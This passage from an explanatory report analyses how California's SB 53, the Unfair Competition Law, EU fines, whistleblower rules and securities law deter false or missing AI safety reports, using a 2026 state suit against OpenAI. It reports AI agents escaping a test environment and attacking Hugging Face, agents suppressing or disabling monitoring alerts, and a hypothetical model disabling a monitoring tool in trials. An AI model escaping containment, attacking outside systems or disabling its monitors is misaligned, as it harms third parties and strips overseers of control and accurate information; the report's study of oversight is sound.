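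The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, and the attorney general had announced no case over the tiers by early December. If the one-year limit applies, he has until June 2027 to sue over GPT-5.6 preview.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the intrusion to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On that view, OpenAI could have said nothing to the Office of Emergency Services without risking a penalty for a missing report.

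The result follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury.

The intrusion falls outside another category because that category is limited to "catastrophic risk." SB 53 names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one such danger, but this one was far too small to qualify. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which is nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

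Only the category for models that use "deceptive techniques" against their developer leaves much room for argument. But breaking out of a closed environment is not necessarily deceptive, because an agent that exploits a software flaw while nobody is watching evades its developer's controls without misleading anyone.

The attorney general's own complaint makes deception harder to show, because agents have less need to deceive a company that monitors them poorly. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

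A later disclosure fits the category better. According to Boone, the complaint notes that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work and hid it from the company, the only remaining requirement would be that the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

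The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it applied to loss of control even without injury. Senator Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the senator's earlier, broader bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

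### The attorney general's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the intrusion in September. On September 30, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General: *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

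Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Other allegations bear directly on misreporting because they concern what the company told the public and the state. OpenAI had not yet answered them in court, but its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in statements to the press.

| What the attorney general alleges | What OpenAI has replied |
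|---|---|
| OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents | It has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July and published detailed technical and independent reports |
| It obstructed the investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so |
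| It misled customers and the public about its safeguards and monitoring | It takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards; every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge |

The figure of 27 comes from Xinhua's account of the complaint. OpenAI's published statements do not explain the difference. The incidents may have been counted differently, since a company could describe several related escapes as one public incident. Even if they were counted the same way, leaving 50 or more undisclosed would not by itself violate SB 53. OpenAI had to report only those that met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and possibly none did.

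The obstruction claim concerns OpenAI's response to the subpoena. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying the company handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the further allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

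SB 53 does not penalise companies for giving the attorney general incomplete answers. If an answer is incomplete, he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, whereas the European Commission can fine the company directly. Now that Bonta has sued, he can also gather evidence through the ordinary procedures of a civil case, including questioning OpenAI's employees under oath.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Neither side had announced a further filing by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

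### Does the suit use SB 53 at all?

The suit does not appear to seek SB 53's $1 million penalties. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. The civil penalties that Xinhua and Headwaters Wire describe are the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation.

SB 53 could still play a part, because the attorney general can use a breach of it to prove an "unlawful" business practice under the older law. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. That failure would breach SB 53 only if the Preparedness Framework counts as part of the framework that SB 53 requires. The complaint's opening allegations, however, do not mention SB 53 and instead cite the company's broken "internal policies"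 as evidence that its public assurances were misleading.

OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project could cause the company legal trouble. To excuse the missing risk tiers, OpenAI would want a court to treat its Preparedness Framework as part of how it implements the Frontier Governance Framework. If the court agreed, the monitoring promises in the Preparedness Framework might also become enforceable under SB 53. If the court treated the documents as separate, OpenAI would have a stronger defence on monitoring but a weaker one on the tiers.

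The attorney general can still ask to add an SB 53 claim. For a false statement made or a promise broken in July 2026, the deadline is probably July 2027.

### What the older law offers

The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim, so the test is much easier to meet than the one for ordinary fraud. The claim also does not have to concern catastrophic risk. A false claim that employees watch every cybersecurity test could count as fraudulent even if no test could cause a billion dollars of damage.

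| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can owe a penalty | Large frontier developers | Any business |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant |
| What determines the amount | Severity | Seriousness, number of violations, persistence, duration, wilfulness and the defendant's wealth, among other things |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general, district attorneys and some other local government lawyers |
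| Can a court order a company to change its conduct? | Not under the penalty clause | Yes |
| Can a company lose its profits? | No | Yes, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Time limit | Probably one year | Four years |

A $2,500 penalty looks trivial beside $1 million, so the number of violations matters a great deal. If N is the number of violations by each defendant and D the number of defendants, then

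maximum penalty = $2,500 × N × D

If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half of a single SB 53 penalty. If 100,000 Californian customers had received a misleading assurance about monitoring, and the court counted violations per customer, as California courts have done in some consumer cases, the maximum would be $500 million. The suit could therefore cost OpenAI far more if the state can prove that the company misled its customers than if it can prove only that agents escaped. A judge could still set a far lower amount for each violation.

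The older law also allows injunctions, which may matter more than the penalties in a dispute over missing information. A court could order OpenAI to disclose further incidents or to correct what it says about its monitoring. A company that intentionally violates such an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. That is still a small sum for OpenAI, but a court can also punish disobedience as contempt.

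Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Private plaintiffs normally cannot obtain such profits under the Unfair Competition Law, because the California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that they can recover only their own money or property. Since 2024, however, state law has expressly allowed the attorney general to seek them. The state would have to link the profits to the misconduct. If a bank signed a $30 million contract because OpenAI had falsely assured it that staff monitored every test, the state could plausibly seek the profit on that contract. The link is much harder to show for internal experiments that brought in no revenue.

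The public nuisance claim is about danger, so misreporting matters to it mainly as evidence. The claim could still prove expensive for OpenAI. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. They had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI might be ordered to monitor or isolate its tests better. The state argues in its complaint that it has reason to fear rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI will presumably answer that a fear of future attacks is not yet a nuisance.

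### How well does it fit misreporting?

The Unfair Competition Law works best against false statements to the public. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because Nike made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. A developer's claims about how it tests and monitors its models look similar.

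The older law is harder to apply to confidential filings. If a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary that reports no failed safety tests when there were 14, customers never see it, so it is unlikely to deceive the public. The attorney general would instead have to argue that the summary was "unlawful" because it broke SB 53. That would require proving the SB 53 violation, for which he could seek that law's larger penalty directly. The older law would mainly let him ask for an injunction as well.

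It is also unclear whether a company can break the older law by staying silent about an incident that SB 53 does not require it to report. The attorney general could call the silence "unfair". OpenAI could respond that the legislature deliberately narrowed the list of reportable incidents in 2025, and that a court should not widen it again. In the leading case, *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But the court distinguished between permitting conduct and failing to forbid it. SB 53 does not say that companies may hide smaller incidents, and it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general probably has the better argument. He would still need to persuade a judge that the silence was unfair, which is much less certain than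 proving that a company missed a 15-day deadline.

Private groups can use the same law, but not to obtain penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs, who also include Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, allege that the companies' systems are already breaking the law and causing harm without human direction, and that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it.

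Unlike the attorney general, these groups must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. This is a serious obstacle for an advocacy group that no AI agent has attacked. They may be able to rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, not counting time spent on the lawsuit itself. If the groups meet the test, they could demand incident records through the court from all five developers, including four that Bonta has not sued.

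## Are the maximum fines large enough to make honest reporting pay?

The state penalties are too small to deter a large developer from a false report that would earn it tens of millions of dollars. The EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter most such reports, provided the Commission is willing to impose a substantial part of it. Investor lawsuits and lost customers could cost a company more than the state penalties, but those losses are hard to predict.

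### When misreporting pays

Economists usually analyse penalties as Becker (1974) did in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in an economics dictionary, compare the offender's gain with the expected fine. For a developer that cares only about money, misreporting pays if

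G > p × F + L

- G is the extra profit from misreporting, compared with sending an honest report on time.
- p is the probability that the authorities discover the misreporting and succeed in penalising it.
- F is the fine they then impose, so p × F is the expected penalty.
- L is whatever else the company expects to lose because it misreported, such as damages to investors, weighted by the chance of losing it.

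Suppose a false report would earn a company $2 million (G), the chance of a penalty is 10% (p), the fine is $1 million and L is $500,000. The expected fine plus L is $600,000, so the company can expect to gain $1.4 million by lying. The fine would have to exceed (G − L) / p, or $15 million, to make lying unprofitable.

If G − L is greater than F, misreporting pays even when p is 100%. A state with a low cap on fines therefore can't always deter misreporting by investigating more.

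The formula treats a certain loss of $100,000 as equal to a 10% chance of losing $1 million. That is reasonable for a company with billions in the bank, but less so for an executive who fears prison. The formula also leaves out court errors. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly penalising honest companies weakens deterrence just as wrongly clearing guilty ones does, because honesty then carries a risk too. If courts wrongly clear 30% of the guilty companies that the authorities pursue, and an honest company is a third as likely to be fined as a guilty one, the guilty company's expected fine is higher by only about 47% of p × F. Vague terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" make both kinds of error more likely.

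In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest case, the best fine is h / p, where h is the harm the offence causes and p is the chance of being fined. This allows some offences, because people will still offend if they gain more than others lose. Suppose hiding a bad test result raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a thousand. The expected harm is $1 million, so if p is 10%, the fine should be $10 million. California's $1 million cap is a tenth of that, so it would be too low even by this more lenient standard. But nobody can estimate the increase in accident risk with any confidence, which makes h / p hard to use for setting a real penalty.

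### The maximum fines beside revenue

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI, with revenue of $10 billion that quarter, took about thirteen minutes to bring in the same amount (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The companies count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

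The maximum EU fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so a fine decided in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), which puts its maximum fine, at 3%, at about $138 million. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, based on leaked audited statements, so its maximum would be $392 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion.

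The last row of the table shows a developer with revenue just above the states' $500 million threshold. The EU's fixed sum of €15 million (about $17 million at $1.15 per euro) applies to this developer.

| Company | Revenue used for the comparison | Time to take in $1 million | Highest EU fine if decided in 2026 | Time to take in that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion a quarter | 8 minutes | $138 million | 18 hours |
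| OpenAI | $10 billion a quarter | 13 minutes | $392 million | 3.6 days |
| Alphabet | $403 billion a year | 78 seconds | $12.1 billion | 11 days |
| Developer just above the state threshold | $500 million a year | 17.5 hours | €15 million | 13 days |

For a company with steady revenue, 3% of turnover is always about 11 days' worth. Anthropic's 18 hours is so much shorter because the company has grown so fast. As a share of current revenue, the EU ceiling is

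3% × (last year's revenue ÷ current yearly revenue)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the maximum fine of $138 million would be 0.2% of that. The same calculation gives about 1% for OpenAI.

This gap closes quickly because the revenue base changes every January. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and Anthropic's ceiling will rise in January from $138 million to about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's would rise to about $970 million on the same assumption. The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings, so it is very unlikely to fine either company before the higher ceilings apply.

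The state maximum fines are fixed, so they shrink relative to revenue every quarter for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic was taking in $1.4 billion a quarter, so a $1 million fine equaled about 95 minutes of revenue. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, call the stakes under New York's penalties "modest".

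### One omitted result under each regime

Suppose a developer earns a steady $40 billion a year, about OpenAI's pace in the third quarter of 2026. Shortly before a release, its testers find that the new model disabled a monitoring tool in several trials. If the company reports the result, it will delay the release by a week to fix the model and retest it. Instead, it leaves the result out and releases the model on time.

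The company takes in about $770 million a week. If the new model would increase this by 5%, or $38 million, and the company keeps 40% of the increase after paying for computing, the gain from leaving out the result, G, is about $15 million. The 40% is close to what Anthropic keeps. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, which leaves 42%.

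This example also assumes that each regime required disclosure of the result. In the three states, it belonged in the transparency report. In the EU, the Commission had formally requested it. Under the 2023 order, it would have belonged in an answer to the Commerce Department's survey. The table counts one violation under each law and sets L at zero for now.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Expected penalty if p = 5% | If p = 20% | If p = 50% | Value of p at which it equals G |
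|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, ordinary limit for one false statement | $500,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | None |
| 2023 order, twice the gain | $30 million | $1.5 million | $6 million | $15 million | 50% |
| California, New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | None |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $150,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million | None |
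| All three states, first violation | $3 million | $150,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million | None |
| All three states, later violation | $7 million | $350,000 | $1.4 million | $3.5 million | None |
| EU | $1.2 billion | $60 million | $240 million | $600 million | 1.25% |

The state penalties would not deter this company even if it were certain to pay them. After paying the maximum to all three states for a first violation, it would still be $12 million better off than if it had reported the result. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 1.25%.

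The federal maximum fine of twice the gain deters only if p is above 50%, whatever the size of the gain, because the fine grows in proportion to G. But the table leaves out the five years in prison that the person who lied would risk, which would probably matter more to them than any fine on the company.

Managers decide what to report, but the company pays the fine. A manager whose $2 million bonus depends on an on-time release gains from an omission that keeps the release on schedule, even if the company loses. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing a large enough expected fine will supervise its employees and change what it pays them for. But an expected penalty of $200,000 gives a company little reason to change its bonuses.

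The result also depends heavily on the 5% increase. If customers would simply wait a week, most of the revenue would arrive anyway, and the delay might cost only $500,000 in staff time and idle computers. One state's $1 million maximum would then deter the company if p were above 50%, and the three states' combined maximum would do so above about 17%. If a competitor would use the week to win a $1 billion contract, G would be about $400 million at the same 40% margin, and even the EU's maximum fine would deter the company only if p were above a third. A company deciding whether to lie can only guess how likely regulators are to discover an omission like this. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this guess, rather than the true probability, affects what people do.

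### Why revenue is a poor guide to the gain

Whether a fine is large enough depends on how much the company gains by misreporting. Critics of low fines often compare them with revenue, but revenue measures how easily a company can pay. Suppose an employee at Anthropic put off a routine filing to save two days of work, worth $5,000. An expected penalty of $50,000 would be ten times the saving, which is a good reason to file on time whether the company earned $500 million a year or $500 billion.

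A smaller company may gain more than Alphabet from the same lie. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a week's delay to one AI model might barely affect it. But a start-up with $600 million in yearly revenue might be trying to raise $5 billion from investors who would pay 2% less for its shares if they knew about a failed safety test. Hiding the test would be worth $100 million, a sixth of the start-up's revenue.

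Large companies can also gain this way. Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). For any company raising that much, bad news that lowered the share price by 1% would cost $813 million, far more than the states could recover for a single false report.

Still, a company that sells more usually loses more from a delay, so a percentage of turnover tracks the gain from avoiding one better than a fixed sum does, even if only loosely. Ability to pay limits deterrence only when a fine exceeds what the company owns, since nobody can collect the rest. That is not a concern with the largest developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic, for example, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, despite an operating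 loss for the quarter.

### Why the ceiling is not the likely fine

Courts and the Commission usually should not impose the maximum penalties assumed in the table, because the three states tie the penalty to the severity of the violation and an EU fine must be proportionate. One omitted result that led to no harm would be a weak case for either maximum.

In the example, with p at 20%, the Commission would need to impose a fine of at least $75 million to offset a gain of $15 million. That is about 6% of the ceiling, so the Commission could deter the company without treating the case as extreme. A $10 million fine would make headlines but would leave the company with a $5 million profit even if p were 100%. The penalties regulators have imposed in other industries are a better guide to F than these ceilings.

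Judges also have a reason to keep penalties for minor violations low. If a company already faces the maximum for a small omission, it risks no further penalty by hiding something worse. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for making sanctions rise with the harm, so that even an offender has a reason to choose the less harmful offence.

A low cap leaves little room to scale fines to the seriousness of the violation. In California, the fine for anything from a late form to a concealed test on biological weapons must fall between zero and $1 million per violation. If a court imposes $100,000 for the late form, it can fine the worst lie only ten times as much. In the EU, the Commission could impose the same fine for a late form and still fine this developer up to 12,000 times as much for the worst lie.

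### The company that is already late

A company that has missed a deadline may prefer to stay silent, because a late report reveals the violation. When only fines matter, it will report if

fine for reporting late < p × fine for continued silence

Suppose a developer misses California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident and has a 10% chance of being fined if it stays silent. The fine can't exceed $1 million, so the expected cost of silence is at most $100,000. The company therefore gains by reporting only if it expects to pay less than that for being late. SB 53 promises no discount for late reports. A court could treat a violation as less severe if the company reported it voluntarily, but the company can't count on that.

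Polinsky and Shavell show that such a discount need not encourage violations. If staying silent costs a company an expected $100,000 and reporting late costs $99,000, the company prefers to report, but missing the deadline is still almost as expensive as before. The government also learns about the accident while it may still be able to limit the harm.

Another way to change the choice is to increase the penalty the longer the silence lasts, as two other California laws do. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, which enforces a law on labelling AI-generated content, counts each day as a separate violation with a penalty of $5,000. *Financial Code section 5310* has a basic maximum of $1 million, like SB 53, but lets the penalty for a continuing violation grow by up to $1 million a day to a total of $5 million. It also has a separate rule for violators who profit.

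If SB 53 worked like the Financial Code, the maximum fine would reach $5 million after five days of silence. With p at 10%, the expected fine for continued silence would be up to $500,000 instead of $100,000, so a company would report if it expected a smaller fine for doing so. This is a real improvement, but the incentive would stop growing after the fifth day, and a company that expected to pay the full $1 million for reporting one day late would still stay silent. A daily penalty works best together with leniency for companies that come forward.

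### Lawsuits by investors

L can be much larger than the expected state penalties, especially for a company with public shareholders. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. American securities law punishes material false statements to investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, and investors do not have to prove that the company knew a statement in it was false. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, but investors must prove intent or recklessness.

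These documents now discuss AI safety. 吕 reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that the company may soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy, at which AI greatly speeds up progress in the field. The prospectus adds that the company had not found that any existing model met the threshold. Investors could sue a developer that told them something like this while its own results clearly showed the opposite.

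To see how much this might add to L, suppose investors buy $81.3 billion of shares in a public offering and lose 2%, or about $1.6 billion, when a false safety claim comes to light. Large securities cases usually settle for a small part of investors' losses, so assume a settlement of 5%, or $81 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, L is about $16 million. That is roughly 80 times the expected penalty in California at the same probability. It is also slightly more than the $15 million gain in the worked example, so on these figures the threat of a lawsuit would make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting.

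Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million over a similar failure to disclose. In 2018, Google found a software fault that had exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+, and did not tell the public for months. Meanwhile, Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet agreed to the payment after a federal appeals court allowed the investors' claims to proceed in *In re Alphabet* (2021).

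But securities law does not cover every false or missing notification. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A company that hides an incident is therefore safer if it has said nothing on the subject. Investors also never see the confidential summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, so they could hardly claim to have relied on a false one. And they have no loss to recover if the share price does not fall when the truth comes out.

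OpenAI is less exposed because it is still private. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November and had put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Rule 10b-5 applies to private share sales too, and a fund that invests billions can afford to sue. But a large class action is much harder without a public share price that millions of buyers relied on.

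Insurance can also reduce L, since companies commonly insure themselves against shareholder suits. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus of liabilities that insurance might not pay for, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Insurance also can't protect executives from prison. Wilful securities fraud is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so an executive who approves a false safety claim in a prospectus risks far more than under any of the state AI laws.

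### Lost trust

Customers may leave a developer they catch lying. A bank or hospital that relies on a model may care a great deal whether the developer's test results are true. According to Dina's report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and the company warned that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts.

Suppose the developer in the worked example would lose 1% of its sales for a year if the omission were discovered. That is $400 million in revenue, or $160 million after computing costs. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $32 million, more than twice what the company gained from the omission. A loss of less than half a percent of sales would be enough to make honest reporting more profitable.

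Customers might not react even that strongly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, and its revenue rose by almost 50% in that quarter. Anthropic had also disclosed attacks by its models on outside organisations, yet its shares sold above the proposed price range and rose on the first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). But new models and price cuts helped OpenAI's sales, which might have grown even faster without the intrusion. Customers may also be less forgiving of a company that covers up an accident than of these two, which disclosed theirs.

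If customers do forgive accidents, a company gains little by hiding them. The evidence that L is small therefore also suggests that G is small, at least for incidents. It is less informative about the gain from hiding a test result that would delay a release.

Regulators can also lose trust in a developer. One that has misled the European Commission can expect more requests for information, and perhaps a demand for access to its models. In an extreme case, the Commission could restrict a model. If Europe supplied a fifth of the developer's $40 billion in annual revenue, a month without European sales would cost it about $670 million, though the company would discount that sum heavily because such a restriction is very unlikely.

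### Does a fine become a price?

The formula treats a fine as a cost of doing business. Some experimental evidence suggests that a small fine can encourage people to think that way. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

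One explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. A developer might similarly come to see $1 million as the price of keeping an incident quiet. This could weaken an existing habit of disclosure, since Anthropic says SB 53 formalised what it and many other developers already did.

The comparison with day-care fines has limits. The day-care centres charged the fine routinely, and nobody accused the parents of breaking the law. To collect a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general has to sue the company and prove a violation in public, so few companies would see the penalty as a service charge. The parents also knew exactly how much they would pay for being late, while a developer that hides an incident does not know how investors, customers or other regulators would respond if they found out.

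Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a company may treat a fine as a price. The American corporate law scholars Easterbrook and Fischel argued in 1982 that managers not only may but should break economic regulations when it is profitable. On this view, a company that pays a correctly set fine owes society nothing more. The argument is weak when the fine is far below the harm, and weaker still for false reports, because without accurate reports a government can't tell how large the harm might be.

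A court in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, took the opposite view in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a mining company that had repeatedly broken safety rules. The court wrote that directors may not knowingly run a company unlawfully, even if they believe doing so will be profitable. A board that decided to hide incidents and budget $3 million for the penalties would breach its duty to the company, and shareholders could sue the directors personally.

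Employees may also report honestly because they think it is right, or because they would be ashamed if colleagues found out they had lied. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such norms can partly replace law enforcement, but add that norms often fail when the private gain is large or when other people are unlikely to notice the offence. Both conditions can hold for a confidential summary of safety tests just before a major release.

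The rule in *Massey* also helps little if the decision never reaches the board. An engineer might decide that a faulty test caused 14 failed trials and delete them, and the manager who signs the summary might not ask about it. No director then has to choose between the law and the release date, and no one compares G with the expected penalty.

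## How likely is a false or missing report to be found out?

The chance of discovery depends mostly on who can see the evidence. Anyone can notice that a developer has not published its safety framework. But if a developer understates the results of an internal test, perhaps five employees know, and the state will probably never find out unless one of them talks.

SB 53 does not require any official to check that a notification is true. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or demand records.

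### Employees who speak up

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies. An accountant who notices that the computing bills do not match the reported training run probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

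A developer may not punish a covered employee for taking a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The danger test is hard to meet because the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. An employee who exposes a false summary usually doesn't have to meet it, because the false summary violates SB 53. But if spies copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company has no duty to report the theft, so an employee who reveals it would have to meet the danger test.

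*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. These changes matter less for misreporting than for dangers that companies may lawfully keep quiet about, because an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves that older law, which would therefore protect the accountant for reporting the false figure to an agency if the figure broke SB 53. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

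A covered employee who is dismissed can sue, and need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can block the retaliation while the case continues, even during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. But SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and no court order can make other AI companies hire a known whistleblower.

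Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an engineer deletes 14 failed trials from a summary, a colleague can use this channel to alert the board, which could then no longer claim it did not know. But anonymity gives the colleague little protection if only three people saw the original results.

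Illinois will have very similar protections from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and independent contractors. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers contractors too. But it is unclear how much it would help an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

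### Outside auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo audits. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the Illinois governor signed the act, explains that auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The audit report must describe material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls and state what kind of information the auditor reviewed.

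An auditor with this access could catch lies that no outsider would notice. If a company publishes a report of zero failures in 200 trials, the auditor could ask for the logs and find 14. An auditor is much less likely to find an incident that the company never recorded.

The audit's scope is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster describe it as a check on the act's requirements for safety frameworks, while the California committee refers to the bill's requirements generally. On the narrower reading, an auditor would examine the company's procedure for handling incidents, which the framework must describe, but might not check whether each incident report was true.

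The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. The California committee's analysis quotes a proposal by Anthropic for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer's money.

The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a suspicious investigator knows which document to demand.

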